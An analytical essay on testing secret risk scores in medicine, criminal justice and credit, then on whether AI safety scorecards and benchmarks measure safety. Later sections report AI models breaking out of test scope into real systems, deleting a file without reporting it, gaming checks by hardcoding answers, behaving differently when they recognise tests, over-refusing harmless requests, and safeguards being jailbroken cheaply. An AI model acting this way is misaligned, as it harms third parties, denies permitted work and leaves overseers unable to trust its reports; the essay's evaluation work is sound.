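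In a later paper, *Does Voluntary ESG Reporting Resolve Disagreement among ESG Rating Agencies?*, Kimbrough, Wang and colleagues found that agencies disagreed less about companies that chose to publish a separate ESG report. This is compatible with the result from Christensen and colleagues, who measured how much ESG information companies disclosed. A coherent report may help raters where more scattered data doesn't. For AI companies, that would support standard reports like the ones Stanford CRFM requests for its transparency index. Only 30 per cent of the companies it contacted in 2025 agreed to submit one, down from 74 per cent the year before.

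Christensen and colleagues also found that raters disagreed more about outcomes, such as emissions or injuries, than about policies, and that disclosure increased disagreement more for outcomes. SaferAI grades only policies. FLI has moved towards outcomes by adding indicators for serious incidents and military use. If AI raters behave like ESG raters, their grades will differ most on those topics.

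## What have outside tests of secret risk scores found?

In external validation, outsiders compare a score with what later happened in new cases, which is a stronger test than checking whether raters agree. There are no such outcomes yet for AI safety scores, but outsiders have tested secret scores in medicine, criminal justice and finance. A hospital alarm for sepsis did much worse than its maker had reported. A court score for reoffending was about as accurate as untrained people, while the credit scores behind US mortgages do rank borrowers by risk. The testers could find this out without the formula, as long as they had the scores, the outcomes and enough independence to publish an unwelcome result.

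### A sepsis alarm that missed two cases in three

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection that damages the organs, and early treatment saves lives. In 2018 Epic Systems, which makes patient-record software, released a model that scores each hospital patient's risk of sepsis. Epic built it from more than 400,000 patient encounters at three health systems between 2013 and 2015, according to Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model*. Hundreds of hospitals adopted the model.

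Wong, Otles and colleagues describe their paper, *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2021), as the first independent test of the model. They compared the model's scores with the records of 38,455 hospital stays at Michigan Medicine, the University of Michigan's health system. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of the stays, or 7 per cent.

The usual summary of such a test is the AUC (area under the curve), the probability that a randomly chosen patient with the condition gets a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect score gives 1. Epic had reported an AUC between 0.76 and 0.83, but in Michigan it was 0.63.

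The AUC covers every possible threshold for an alert, but a hospital has to pick one. At the threshold Michigan used, the sensitivity was 33 per cent, meaning that a third of the patients with sepsis triggered an alert. The specificity was 83 per cent, so 83 per cent of the patients without sepsis triggered none. The positive predictive value, the share of alerts that are correct, was 12 per cent. It depends on how common the condition is:

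positive predictive value = (sensitivity × prevalence) ÷ [sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence)]

With the Michigan figures this is

(0.33 × 0.066) ÷ (0.33 × 0.066 + 0.17 × 0.934) = 0.12

In round numbers, the model raised alerts in 6,900 hospital stays, 840 of which involved sepsis, and missed another 1,700 sepsis cases. Only 7 per cent of the sepsis cases were ones that the model caught and clinicians had missed.

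An Epic spokesperson responded in Fierce Healthcare's *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model falls short among Michigan Medicine patients* that the researchers had ignored the tuning a hospital should do before using the model, and had chosen a low threshold better suited to a rapid-response team that wants to flag more possible cases. The threshold was within the range Epic suggested. A higher one would produce fewer false alarms but miss even more cases, and the choice of threshold can't explain a low AUC.

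Epic also denied that the formula was secret, since administrators at customer hospitals could see it and its inputs on their own systems. Although the formula was hidden only from the public, about three years passed before anyone published an independent test. Buyers evidently did not learn how well the formula worked from being able to see it.

The two sides also measured different things. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers accepted that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong, but objected that it defined sepsis by billing codes alone. Billing codes are a poor guide to when sepsis began, and an alarm is useful only if it comes before doctors have noticed. The original model also used antibiotics as an input. Doctors give antibiotics when they suspect an infection, so part of the score reflected that suspicion. A buyer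 who had seen all the weights but not Epic's definition of sepsis could easily have misread the reported accuracy.

Results from later tests of the original model varied widely. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* cites AUCs from 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, to 0.83. *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* (Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues, 2024) covered 145,885 visits to two county emergency departments, where sensitivity was 14.7 per cent and the median warning time was zero minutes.

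Conditions can also change within one hospital. Michigan switched the alerts off in April 2020, a few weeks into the COVID-19 pandemic, after nurses complained that there were too many. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* offers two possible reasons: the model may have become less accurate as the mix of patients changed, or staff may have been too busy to handle even accurate alerts.

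### The revised sepsis model

Epic released a second version in November 2022. It combines many decision trees, and each hospital can adjust it using data from its own past patients. Epic reported AUCs of 0.83 to 0.86 at three sites. By August 2025, 95 healthcare organisations with 731 hospitals were using the new version, while more than 100 organisations still had the old one.

Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested the old and new versions of the model on 227,091 patient encounters at four US health systems. The new version triggered the alerts while the old one ran silently. To compare them fairly, the team set the threshold at each site so that 60 per cent of sepsis cases triggered an alert.

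| Where the test took place | Version | Encounters | AUC | Sensitivity | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan Medicine | 1 | 38,455 | 0.63 | 33% | 12% |
| Two county emergency departments | 1 | 145,885 | — | 15% | 8% |
| Four health systems | 1 | 227,091 | 0.65–0.84 | 60% (fixed) | 7–14% |
| Four health systems | 2 | 227,091 | 0.82–0.92 | 60% (fixed) | 13–26% |

The new version performed better than the old one at every site, and this time the outsiders' figures roughly matched Epic's. When the Michigan results came out in 2021, an editorial in the same journal warned that more complex models might be impossible for a hospital to validate. The second version is more complex, but four health systems were still able to validate it by comparing its scores with their patients' records.

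The same score meant different things in different places. The threshold that caught 60 per cent of cases was 14 out of 100 in Michigan and 37 at Emory Healthcare in Georgia. A Michigan hospital that copied Emory's threshold would have caught fewer cases than it expected, and it could not have foreseen this from the formula.

Several choices in the 2026 test probably make the new version look better. Epic advises against using its scores in a patient's first hour if there is no blood count yet, so the team left out patients who developed sepsis in that window. In Michigan, that removed 30 per cent of the cases. The team also defined sepsis by a clinical standard called Sepsis-3. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* explains that Epic had trained the new version on that standard, an advantage the old version did not have.

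Results also depend on whether a test counts patients or individual scores. The model produces a new score every 15 minutes, so a tester can ask whether a patient with sepsis ever triggered an alert or whether each score was right about the next few hours. On the second question, Wong, Currey and colleagues found that a hospital would have to deal with 21 to 35 alerts for each case of sepsis that developed within 12 hours. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation* reports an AUC of 0.86 for the model when it counts patients and 0.62 when it counts individual predictions, so a vendor could accurately quote the higher figure and a nurse the lower one.

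### A secret score for reoffending

COMPAS, short for Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions, rates how likely a defendant is to commit another crime. The company Equivant, formerly Northpointe, owns it. Staff ask people 137 questions after arrest, such as how many of their friends take illegal drugs. The result is a score from 1 to 10. According to *Understanding risk with FOTRES?*, 1 to 4 is low risk, 5 to 7 is medium and 8 to 10 is high.

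In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica examined the risk scores of more than 10,000 people arrested in Broward County, Florida, and checked who reoffended within two years. According to *Algorithmic fairness*, black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely as white ones to have a higher-risk score, and white defendants who did reoffend were almost twice as likely as black ones to have a low-risk score.

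Northpointe rejected the charge of bias, arguing that a given score was about equally reliable for black and white defendants, which is a different definition of fairness. Both sides' figures can be right. In a hypothetical example, two groups each have 1,000 defendants, with 500 future reoffenders in the first and 300 in the second. In each group, the score flags 60 per cent of the future reoffenders, and 60 per cent of the people it flags reoffend. In the first group, it flags 300 reoffenders and 200 other people, so 40 per cent of those who don't reoffend are wrongly flagged. In the second, it flags 180 reoffenders and 120 others, so only 17 per cent of those who don't reoffend are wrongly flagged.

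The general relationship is

false-alarm rate = sensitivity × [p ÷ (1 − p)] × [(1 − v) ÷ v]

where p is the group's rate of reoffending and v is the positive predictive value. If p differs between the groups and the other two figures don't, the false-alarm rates have to differ. Publishing the COMPAS formula would not have settled this dispute, because it is about which kind of equality a court should want.

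Dressel and Farid (2018) compared the accuracy of COMPAS with that of human predictions. They recruited 400 people online, showed each of them 50 short descriptions of real defendants and asked who would reoffend within two years. *The limits of human predictions of recidivism* reports that the participants were right 62 per cent of the time and COMPAS 65 per cent. Dressel and Farid also found that a simple formula using only age and number of previous convictions was about as accurate as COMPAS.

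*The limits of human predictions of recidivism* repeated the experiment with untrained people and found similar results, but statistical formulas did better than people on three other sets of data. The gap was especially large when participants did not learn after each answer whether they had been right, and judges rarely get such prompt feedback. The result for the two-input formula is harder to dismiss. It suggests that most of the 137 questions added little accuracy, and courts could have learned that without seeing the COMPAS weights.

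### Guessing at the formula

ProPublica also tried to work out how COMPAS treats race, which is much harder without the formula. Its journalists fitted a statistical model that predicted the score from age, criminal history, sex and race. Race still helped predict the score after they accounted for the other factors, and they took this as further evidence of bias.

Rudin, Wang and Coker (2018) argue in *The age of secrecy and unfairness in recidivism prediction* that the model was wrong about age. Northpointe's documentation gives the formula for the violent crime score but prints the letter w in place of every weight. It describes the score as a weighted sum of age, age at first arrest, and sub-scores for violence, for education and work, and for past failures to follow court or probation rules. Both age terms have negative weights, so the score should fall in a straight line as people get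 older.

To check this, Rudin and colleagues looked for people arrested for the first time with no known criminal history, who should have the lowest possible score at each age. Under the published formula, their scores plotted against age would form a straight line, but they formed a curve. The team estimated that the general score drops by 0.56 between the ages of 20 and 30 but by only 0.21 between 55 and 65.

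The curve matters because black defendants in the Broward data were younger on average. A straight line fitted to a curve like this one underestimates the scores of the youngest people. If more of them are black, the model can wrongly attribute the difference to race. When Rudin and colleagues subtracted their estimate of the age effect from the scores, adding race barely improved their predictions of the remainder, reducing the typical error of their best model from 0.520 to 0.506.

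That doesn't prove that COMPAS ignores race, because Rudin and colleagues had none of the 22 questionnaire items on education, work and drug use, which may be linked to race, and they could not explain a large part of the score. They found only a weak link between the score and criminal history, which might mean that COMPAS relies heavily on answers about jobs and money, or that some of the data were wrong. They accept that only the designers can confirm their guesses.

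*In Pursuit of Interpretable, Fair and Accurate Machine Learning* (2020) says that later work did not validate ProPublica's findings, but one of the three analyses it cites is Northpointe's own rebuttal. ProPublica's claim about how the formula works is weaker than its finding of a difference in false-alarm rates, because the claim depended on a guess about the formula. Measuring the difference required only scores and outcomes, and the result doesn't depend on how COMPAS handles age. Rudin and colleagues dispute what the difference means, since a rule based on age alone would be just as unfair by that measure.

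### Credit scores and millions of mortgages

Every loan ends in repayment or default, so lenders can routinely test a credit score without knowing how it works. The formulas of FICO and VantageScore, the two main US scores, are secret. FICO publishes only approximate weights for what goes into its score, such as about 15 per cent for length of credit history.

A 2018 law made such testing compulsory for Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, the two companies that buy many US mortgages from lenders. They must validate a credit score model before they ask for its scores. The Federal Housing Finance Agency (FHFA), which regulates them, set out the procedure in *Validation and Approval of Credit Score Models* (2019). The companies first test a model on its own for accuracy, reliability and integrity, then assess how it would work in their business. The accuracy test compares scores with actual defaults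 on mortgages the companies bought.

In October 2022 FHFA approved two new models, FICO 10T and VantageScore 4.0. Both had exceeded the required thresholds, according to FHFA's *Credit Scores*. The public could not see by how much, or which did better. *FHFA's Analysis of Credit Score Models Was Consistent with Applicable Requirements* (2024), from the FHFA Office of Inspector General, found that the agency had done the analysis the rule required. But Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac had marked their submissions as confidential, and their recommendations are blacked out in the published report.

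Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac's recommendations became public in 2026 through a freedom of information request. National Mortgage News' *Calls to rethink FHFA credit changes grow with FOIA reveals* reported that the two companies had wanted to approve only FICO 10T and reject four other models, including VantageScore 4.0, but that FHFA overruled them. This is consistent with the claim that FICO 10T and VantageScore 4.0 both passed the accuracy test, since a model can predict defaults well and still be inconvenient to adopt. But for more than three years before the release, the public knew only that both had passed.

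FHFA and the two companies have been much more open with the data. In July 2024 they released past VantageScore 4.0 scores for tens of millions of loans, along with how the loans turned out, and in July 2026 they did the same for FICO 10T. The data cover loans from April 2013 to September 2025, and anyone can now use them to compare how the two secret formulas performed.

The actuarial firm Milliman did so within a week. Its *Analysis of FICO Score 10T and VantageScore 4.0 predictive power* (Glowacki, Huff and Nunez-Magana, 2026) used 46 million mortgages and the three statistics that Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac proposed in their original call for applications.

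- The Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic is the largest gap, at any cut-off, between the share of defaulters who score below it and the share of other borrowers who do.
- Bottom decile lift measures how many of the defaults fall among the tenth of borrowers with the lowest scores. If 30 per cent of them do, the lift is 3.
- The Gini coefficient is twice the AUC minus 1, so guessing gives 0.

According to FICO's *The GSE Data Is Public*, FICO 10T won on all three and in every year. Its lead on the first was a little over 6 per cent in relative terms, like the difference between 0.53 and 0.50. FICO paid for the study. Hollier (2026) reported in *FICO, VantageScore Continue Battle* that VantageScore had dismissed an earlier Milliman study as full of "statistical swindles". The loan data are now public, so readers who distrust either company can do the calculations themselves.

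VantageScore said that its model identified 13.3 per cent more defaults than Classic FICO, the score that mortgage lenders have used for decades. National Mortgage Professional's *‘Great Credit Score War’ Heats Up* reported that the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, found the two nearly equal. In the institute's recalculation, the riskiest tenth of borrowers accounted for 32.9 per cent of defaults under VantageScore 4.0 and 32.0 per cent under Classic FICO. VantageScore points out that it is still ahead, though the difference is nine defaults in every thousand.

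The choice of loans explains some of the disagreement. An opinion article in National Mortgage News says VantageScore's most dramatic results came from borrowers with FICO scores of 720 or less. Selecting borrowers by one score narrows that score's range and makes it look less informative, while the rival score keeps more of its range. VantageScore replies that a stress test should focus on the borrowers most likely to get into trouble. That's reasonable, but a neutral tester would not use one competitor's score to choose those borrowers.

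The public data are also missing most loans to people with Classic FICO scores under 620, because that was the cut-off. FICO estimates that this reduces the measured strength of Classic FICO by 15 per cent or more. The company has an obvious interest in that figure, but the direction of the effect is right, because most people with the lowest scores did not get loans and so the data cannot show whether they would have repaid.

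FICO also says that VantageScore changed its model after submitting it for validation. If so, FHFA based its approval partly on tests of a version that lenders no longer use.

### When a score changes what it predicts

Once people act on a score, they can alter the outcomes that testers later compare it with. In credit, rejecting risky applicants makes the score look weaker. In the 2026 sepsis test, acting on alerts may have made the score look stronger, because the definition of sepsis required a doctor to order cultures and antibiotics, and an alert may prompt a doctor to order both. Wong, Currey and colleagues found no significant change in sepsis rates after the new version arrived, which suggests that the effect was small. With COMPAS, a judge who keeps a high-scoring defendant in prison prevents some of the crimes that would have confirmed the score.

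An outside tester therefore needs to know both the score and how people used it. The cleanest design is to run the score silently for a while before anyone acts on it. The four health systems could not do this with both sepsis models, because their staff relied on the alerts.

### Finding a mistake in one score

Good average accuracy does little to help a person whose own score is wrong. If clerical errors gave one defendant in a thousand a random score, an AUC of 0.70 would fall by less than 0.001, which is too small a drop for any validation study to detect.

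Such errors are probably common. If clerks get 1 per cent of answers wrong at random, a form with 137 questions has 1.4 errors on average, and about three in four forms have at least one. Rudin and colleagues found people in the Broward data with long criminal records and the lowest possible risk score. One had convictions or charges for trafficking cocaine and for battery of a pregnant woman. The researchers suspect wrong or missing inputs but can't be sure, because the score might include something they could not see.

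Glenn Rodríguez, a prisoner, discovered a mistake on his COMPAS form only after a parole board had turned him down. He could identify the wrong answer but couldn't show that it had changed his score, because he didn't have the formula, and the decision stood. Northpointe could have settled the question by recalculating his score with the right answer, without revealing any weights.

In *State v. Loomis* (2016), Eric Loomis argued before the Wisconsin Supreme Court that a judge had violated his right to due process by consulting a COMPAS score whose workings Loomis couldn't examine. The court ruled against him, partly because he could check the answers and public records that went into the score. But it required that judges receive a written warning about the tool's limitations, including its secrecy, and said that the score must not decide a sentence by itself. The Rodríguez case shows a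 gap in the court's reasoning, because heQ had checked his answers and found the error, but this did not help him.

US credit law lets borrowers see their credit reports and dispute wrong entries, and it requires a lender that turns them down to give its main reasons. Borrowers still can't recompute their scores themselves, but they can get an error corrected and a new score calculated.

Van Calster and others argued in a 2019 article on predictive analytics in health care that developers should publish the algorithm behind any medical prediction, so that independent researchers can validate it, see how its performance varies between places and over time, and refine or update it. Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues (2023) made the point about varying performance more bluntly in the title of another paper, *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model*. The sepsis results support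 that point, since a single good test would have been weak evidence of how the score would perform at the next hospital.

Their first reason is weaker where a customer has scores and outcomes, as Michigan Medicine did. But outsiders without that access have to wait for the owner or a customer to release the data, and the public waited almost four years after FHFA approved FICO 10T to get the scores. The argument about updating is stronger, because a hospital that finds a secret model performing badly can change the alert threshold but can't fix the formula unless the vendor lets it.

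Publishing the formula does not prevent mistakes either. In California, someone mistyped a defendant's criminal history into a simple, public scoring system, and the defendant was released and killed a bystander. But when the formula is public, anyone with the correct record can work out what the score should have been. An AI company can do this with its marks from SaferAI, but a company graded by the Future of Life Institute is closer to Rodríguez's position, because it can't show that a mistake in the evidence lowered its grade.

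## Do AI safety scores measure safety?

There is little evidence yet that companies with higher AI safety scores cause less harm. The best-rated companies have done well in some later tests by outsiders, so the scores probably reflect some real differences between companies. But those companies are also the richest, and scorecards depend heavily on what companies write down. Leaderboards measure how models behave, but only in tests, which models can sometimes recognise.

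### Outcomes to check a score against

Hospitals could check a sepsis score against thousands of cases. AI catastrophes are so rare that even a perfect safety score would have nothing to match. Suppose one company's practices leave a 0.1 per cent chance of a catastrophe each year and another's leave a 1 per cent chance. After ten years, the chance that neither has had one is still

0.999¹⁰ × 0.99¹⁰ = 0.90

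so outsiders would probably see two identical clean records, despite a tenfold difference in risk.

Other outcomes can be checked sooner, such as whether companies keep their commitments. According to the Future of Life Institute, seven of the nine companies it grades signed the Seoul commitments of 2024, which include a promise to publish a safety framework. All but Z.ai and Mistral have published one. That fits the Institute's ranking fairly well, but it is weak evidence for the ranking because the Institute already counts frameworks in its score.

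The ranking poorly reflects companies' records on pledges to pause development. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta hold the top four places, and all four have weakened or voided their pledges. But counting broken pledges would favour companies that never made any. It would also be difficult, because Stelling and colleagues found many commitments too vague for outsiders to judge easily whether a company had kept them.

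Incidents per use would be a better measure if every company looked equally hard for incidents, but a company that never looked would report none. In July 2026, after searching about 141,000 transcripts, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which its Claude models had broken into outside systems during cybersecurity tests. In September, it reported in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) that this search had missed some transcripts, which contained a fourth incident. It then scanned 481 million transcripts and found no other incidents as serious.

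The denominator of the incident rate is just as uncertain. Anthropic's first scan of the 481 million transcripts flagged 9.2 million for closer review, mostly by looking for signs of internet access. Dividing four incidents by 9.2 million instead of 481 million gives a rate about 50 times higher.

Safety results also depend on test conditions. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes a test by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) in which the model Claude Mythos 5 went beyond the permitted scope in 9 of 43 runs (21 per cent) and affected real people and organisations. AISI had deliberately allowed internet access, and the safeguards on Anthropic's public models were off, so this rate is weak evidence of how the model behaves in ordinary use.

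Later tests by independent groups are easier to compare. In *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), the research organisation FAR.AI estimated what an attacker would have to spend to make four leading models reliably help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. It reported that the safeguards of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol held, while those of xAI's Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro could each be broken for under $300. The Future of Life Institute, which had finished collecting evidence eight weeks earlier, ranked Anthropic first and OpenAI second. A random ranking of the four companies would put those two on top one time in six, so the agreement is encouraging but weak evidence that the ranking measures safety.

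Gray Swan's test of how often models cheat on ordinary tasks gave a similar result. OpenAI and Anthropic models took the seven best places, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026).

Neither result shows that better practices made the models safer. Tegmark told Krishan that the top three companies might be good at safety because they are American, or because they are the richest and have been at it longest, but he declined to speculate. A buyer may not care about the cause, but a regulator who wants Mistral to copy Anthropic's governance needs to know whether that governance made Anthropic's models safer.

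### Good practice or good paperwork?

SaferAI grades what companies promise in writing. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that written commitments may not reflect what companies do, and that their own assessment covers whether a commitment is present, not how good it is. California's SB 53 allows fines of up to $1 million when a large AI developer violates its own written framework, although what counts as a violation is unclear. The threat of a fine should make frameworks a better guide to conduct, but it also gives companies a reason to write vaguer ones, which would lower SaferAI's marks even if nothing else changed.

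The Future of Life Institute tries to assess companies' conduct as well as their documents, and some of its findings show why that is necessary. Its reviewers found that the whistleblowing records of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Alibaba did not match their policies. Meta's policy, for example, scored reasonably well, but the company was enforcing a non-disparagement agreement.

Most of the Institute's evidence still comes from public documents, and it concedes that poor transparency is hard to tell apart from poor practice. If one company follows eight out of ten good practices but documents only four, and a rival follows five and documents them all, a rater who relies on documents would give the rival the higher score. That score would measure accountability more than safety, though there is a reasonable case for scoring this way, because the public can't count on a safeguard that nobody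 outside the company can confirm.

A company can also lose marks for being candid. OpenAI said in its survey response that it had no written requirement to notify any outside body of serious incidents. It was also the only company to disclose when its external testing took place relative to internal use, and it admitted that outsiders had finished testing only after a period of broad internal use. The Institute criticised this delay, but had less to criticise at companies that did not disclose their timing.

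Two of the Institute's indicators for information sharing are especially far removed from harm. One is whether a company answered the Institute's own survey. The other is whether it endorsed the Superintelligence Statement of October 2025, an open letter that the Institute organised. The letter calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it will be safe and controllable. Z.ai's chief executive signed it. Six current employees of Anthropic, five of Google DeepMind and four of OpenAI also signed, but none of those three companies' leaders did.

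Both indicators have some value. The survey brings out information that would otherwise stay private, and the Institute publishes the answers. An endorsement is a public commitment to restraint that others can later hold a company to. But both also reward a company for cooperating or agreeing with its rater. A careful developer might not sign because it thinks a ban is unworkable, and signing takes little effort. Z.ai has no published safety framework and got an F for existential safety.

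The two indicators have little weight, but they could have decided fifth place. Z.ai, which answered the survey, leads Alibaba Cloud, which did neither, by 0.01 points. If reviewers weighted the domain's ten indicators equally, full marks instead of zero on one of them would add

4 ÷ 10 ÷ 6 = 0.07

points to a company's total. Both companies got a D for information sharing, which limits the domain's effect on the gap between them to just under 0.05 points. That is still more than enough to change the order.

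### What the benchmarks pick up

Four more of the Future of Life Institute's indicators are safety benchmark results for one flagship model per company. Higher scores are better in every column of the table except the last. That column averages six measures from the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), and lower is better.

| Model | HELM Safety | AIR-Bench | TrustLLM | CAIS (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
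| Claude Opus 4.7 (Anthropic) | 0.96 | 0.86 | 0.62 | 34.8 |
| GPT-5.5 (OpenAI) | 0.97 | 0.93 | 0.58 | 42.3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google DeepMind) | 0.87 | 0.77 | 0.57 | 57.7 |
| Grok 4.3 (xAI) | 0.87 | 0.77 | 0.57 | 47.1 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.80 | 0.78 | 0.57 | 60.2 |
| GLM 5.1 (Z.ai) | 0.81 | 0.94 | 0.58 | 54.5 |
| Qwen 3.6 Max (Alibaba Cloud) | 0.98 | 0.86 | 0.60 | 56.3 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 0.67 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 69.3 |
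| Muse Spark (Meta) | — | — | — | — |

Alibaba's model leads on HELM Safety, Z.ai's on AIR-Bench, and Anthropic's on the other two benchmarks. Meta's model has no results on any of the four, so Meta's D- for current harms must be based on the domain's other five indicators. Because of that grade, Meta could lose fourth place under different weights.

A model can be overcautious in general and still answer some of the most dangerous questions. AIR-Bench measures how often a model refuses requests that it should refuse, and Z.ai's GLM 5.1 refused them 94 per cent of the time. It scored only 0.46 on XSTest, far below the other models, probably because it also refuses many harmless requests. Yet the CAIS results suggest that it refused fewer than 2 per cent of the expert-level virology questions that specialists had marked as hazardous, while Claude Opus 4.7 refused about 58 per cent.

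Mistral's last place on HELM Safety may come partly from a marking problem. One of the five tests, BBQ, asks multiple-choice questions about social stereotypes and counts only exact matches as correct. Random guessing among its three options would score about 0.33, but Mistral's model scored 0.14 and Google's scored 0.00. Scores that low suggest that the models answered in a format the marking did not accept. The Institute's average of 0.87 for Google must exclude the zero, since including it gives 0.70, but Mistral's average includes its 0.14. Dropping BBQ for every model gives Mistral an average of 0.805 and puts Z.ai last with 0.765.

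Safety benchmarks can also measure general ability by accident. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) took the results of 26 chat models on twelve capability benchmarks and found the weighted combination that varied most between models. They used this combination, which captured 71 per cent of the variation in the results, as each model's capability score. They then calculated the rank correlation between the capability scores and the scores on each safety benchmark.

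| Benchmark | What it tests | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral considerations | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers people prefer | 0.79 |
| Discrim-Eval | Equal treatment of groups in decisions | 0.33 |
| MACHIAVELLI | Avoiding harmful behaviour in text games | −0.50 |
| Sycophancy | Not just repeating the user's preferred answer | −0.67 |

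For comparison, the capability benchmarks had an average correlation of 0.675 with each other. ETHICS and TruthfulQA therefore ranked models much as another capability test would. The more capable models did worse on sycophancy.

The formula behind a score can matter as much as the topic it covers. One common measure of calibration is the Brier score, the average squared difference between a model's confidence and the outcome. A model that is 60 per cent sure of every answer and right 60 per cent of the time is perfectly calibrated, and so is one that is 90 per cent sure and right 90 per cent of the time. But the first has a Brier score of 0.24 and the second has a better, lower score of 0.09. Ren and colleagues found that the Brier score had a correlation of 0.96 with accuracy on one large test, while a measure that isolates calibration had a correlation of only 0.20.

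A safety test can be useful even if its scores correlate strongly with capability, since a more capable model may make fewer harmful mistakes. But a company can then present any larger model as a safety advance, which Ren and colleagues call safetywashing. A weak correlation doesn't show that a test is good. The models they studied are now obsolete, so the exact figures may not hold for current ones. Their argument has influenced newer scorecards, and the Future of Life Institute justifies using the CAIS benchmarks partly because they correlate weakly with capability.

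*Measuring what Matters* (Bean and others, 2025) used 29 expert reviewers to examine the validity of 445 language-model benchmarks. It found problems in how benchmarks defined what they were measuring, chose tasks and scored answers. Only about 16 per cent used statistical tests to compare models. Publishing the weights of a composite score would not fix these problems.

*Seoul Alignment Workshop 2026* (2026), FAR.AI's summary of a July 2026 workshop, mentions further problems with testing newer models: evaluations that give models a fraction of the computing power they get in real use, and benchmarks on which models have overtaken the expert graders.

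### Models that recognise a test

A safety test is informative only if models behave in it roughly as they do elsewhere. Anthropic accepts in its *Risk Report* (2026) that its models may recognise tests more often than the company believes. AISI and Anthropic both found Mythos 5 the most aggressive model they tested. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), however, they disagree about whether newer models behaved better because training had improved them or because they knew they were being evaluated.

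A leaderboard can't separate those explanations from its results alone. Suppose a model never cheats when it recognises a test, and recognises a share *a* of them. Then

measured cheating rate = (1 − *a*) × cheating rate in real work

Suppose a model cheats on 10 per cent of real tasks, but recognises 80 per cent of tests and doesn't cheat on those. Its measured cheating rate is 2 per cent. A model that cheats on 4 per cent of real tasks and never recognises a test has a measured rate of 4 per cent, so it ranks lower although it is safer to use.

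A model could also behave worse if it believes that a situation is a test. If it thinks nobody can get hurt, it may take risks that it would avoid in ordinary work. In the four incidents that Anthropic found, the test instructions described Claude's environment as a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected Claude to real systems.

Models can also exploit flaws in the test itself. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026), from the research institute MIRI, describes AI agents that pass automated checks by writing the expected answers into their code. The US standards agency NIST warns that evaluators increasingly need to watch for such loopholes. An unnoticed loophole can make a model look better than it is on almost any test.

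### One company, many models

Gray Swan's cheating test has 25 scenarios across 11 environments, and Gray Swan repeats each variant five times. In one scenario, a model had to free up space in shared file storage. According to Faisal, it deleted a large file that another team was still using and finished without reporting it.

Among Google's models, Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8.0 per cent of runs, Gemini 4 Hydrogen in 18.6 per cent and Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8 per cent. Neon and Flash are 55 percentage points apart, while Neon and the overall leader, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, are only 7 apart. Flash belongs to an older generation, so progress may explain some of the difference, but Hydrogen is from the same generation as Neon and cheated more than twice as often.

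A single figure for Google would depend on how much people use each model. If 90 per cent of tasks went to Neon and the rest to Flash, the combined rate would be 13.5 per cent. With the shares reversed, it would be 57.3 per cent. The Future of Life Institute uses one flagship model per company, so its results would not show this difference. Its governance grades don't have this problem, because a whistleblowing policy covers the whole company, but a buyer can't use them to choose between the company's models.

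Cheating on ordinary tasks is also only a proxy for serious harm, though there is some evidence that the two are linked. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), or "OpenAI and Anthropic AI agents cheat far less than competitors", cites an August study by Anthropic in which models that learned to cheat during training later behaved badly in more serious ways. This finding makes the test relevant to safety, but it doesn't show how much more dangerous a model with a cheating rate of 60 per cent is than one with a rate of 8 per cent.

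### A grade or a reasoned judgement

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models for dangerous capabilities, took a different approach in October 2026 by reviewing Anthropic's argument that the risk of catastrophe from misaligned models (ones that pursue goals their developers did not intend) had been low in July. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote that Anthropic was probably right, but mainly because its models' capabilities were limited. They gave less credit to its safeguards and alignment training, and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

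No letter grade could convey that judgement. A grader might give Anthropic an A for low current risk, a D for its evidence or a C for the two together, and readers would not know which of these the grade measured. Readers who know the reasons for the judgement can also tell when it will no longer hold. If the risk is low because the models are too weak to do much damage, a more capable model needs a new assessment even if the company's practices stay the same.

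Anthropic's report makes this kind of criticism easier by breaking its argument into eight main claims. One is that the models are unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities, and another is that the company's threat modelling is sufficient. A critic can reject either one and explain how the overall conclusion changes.

In November METR reached another mixed conclusion in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). It agreed that the catastrophic risk from AI automating research had been low, but thought that the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. A reader who saw only "low risk" would not have known that the threshold might have been crossed.

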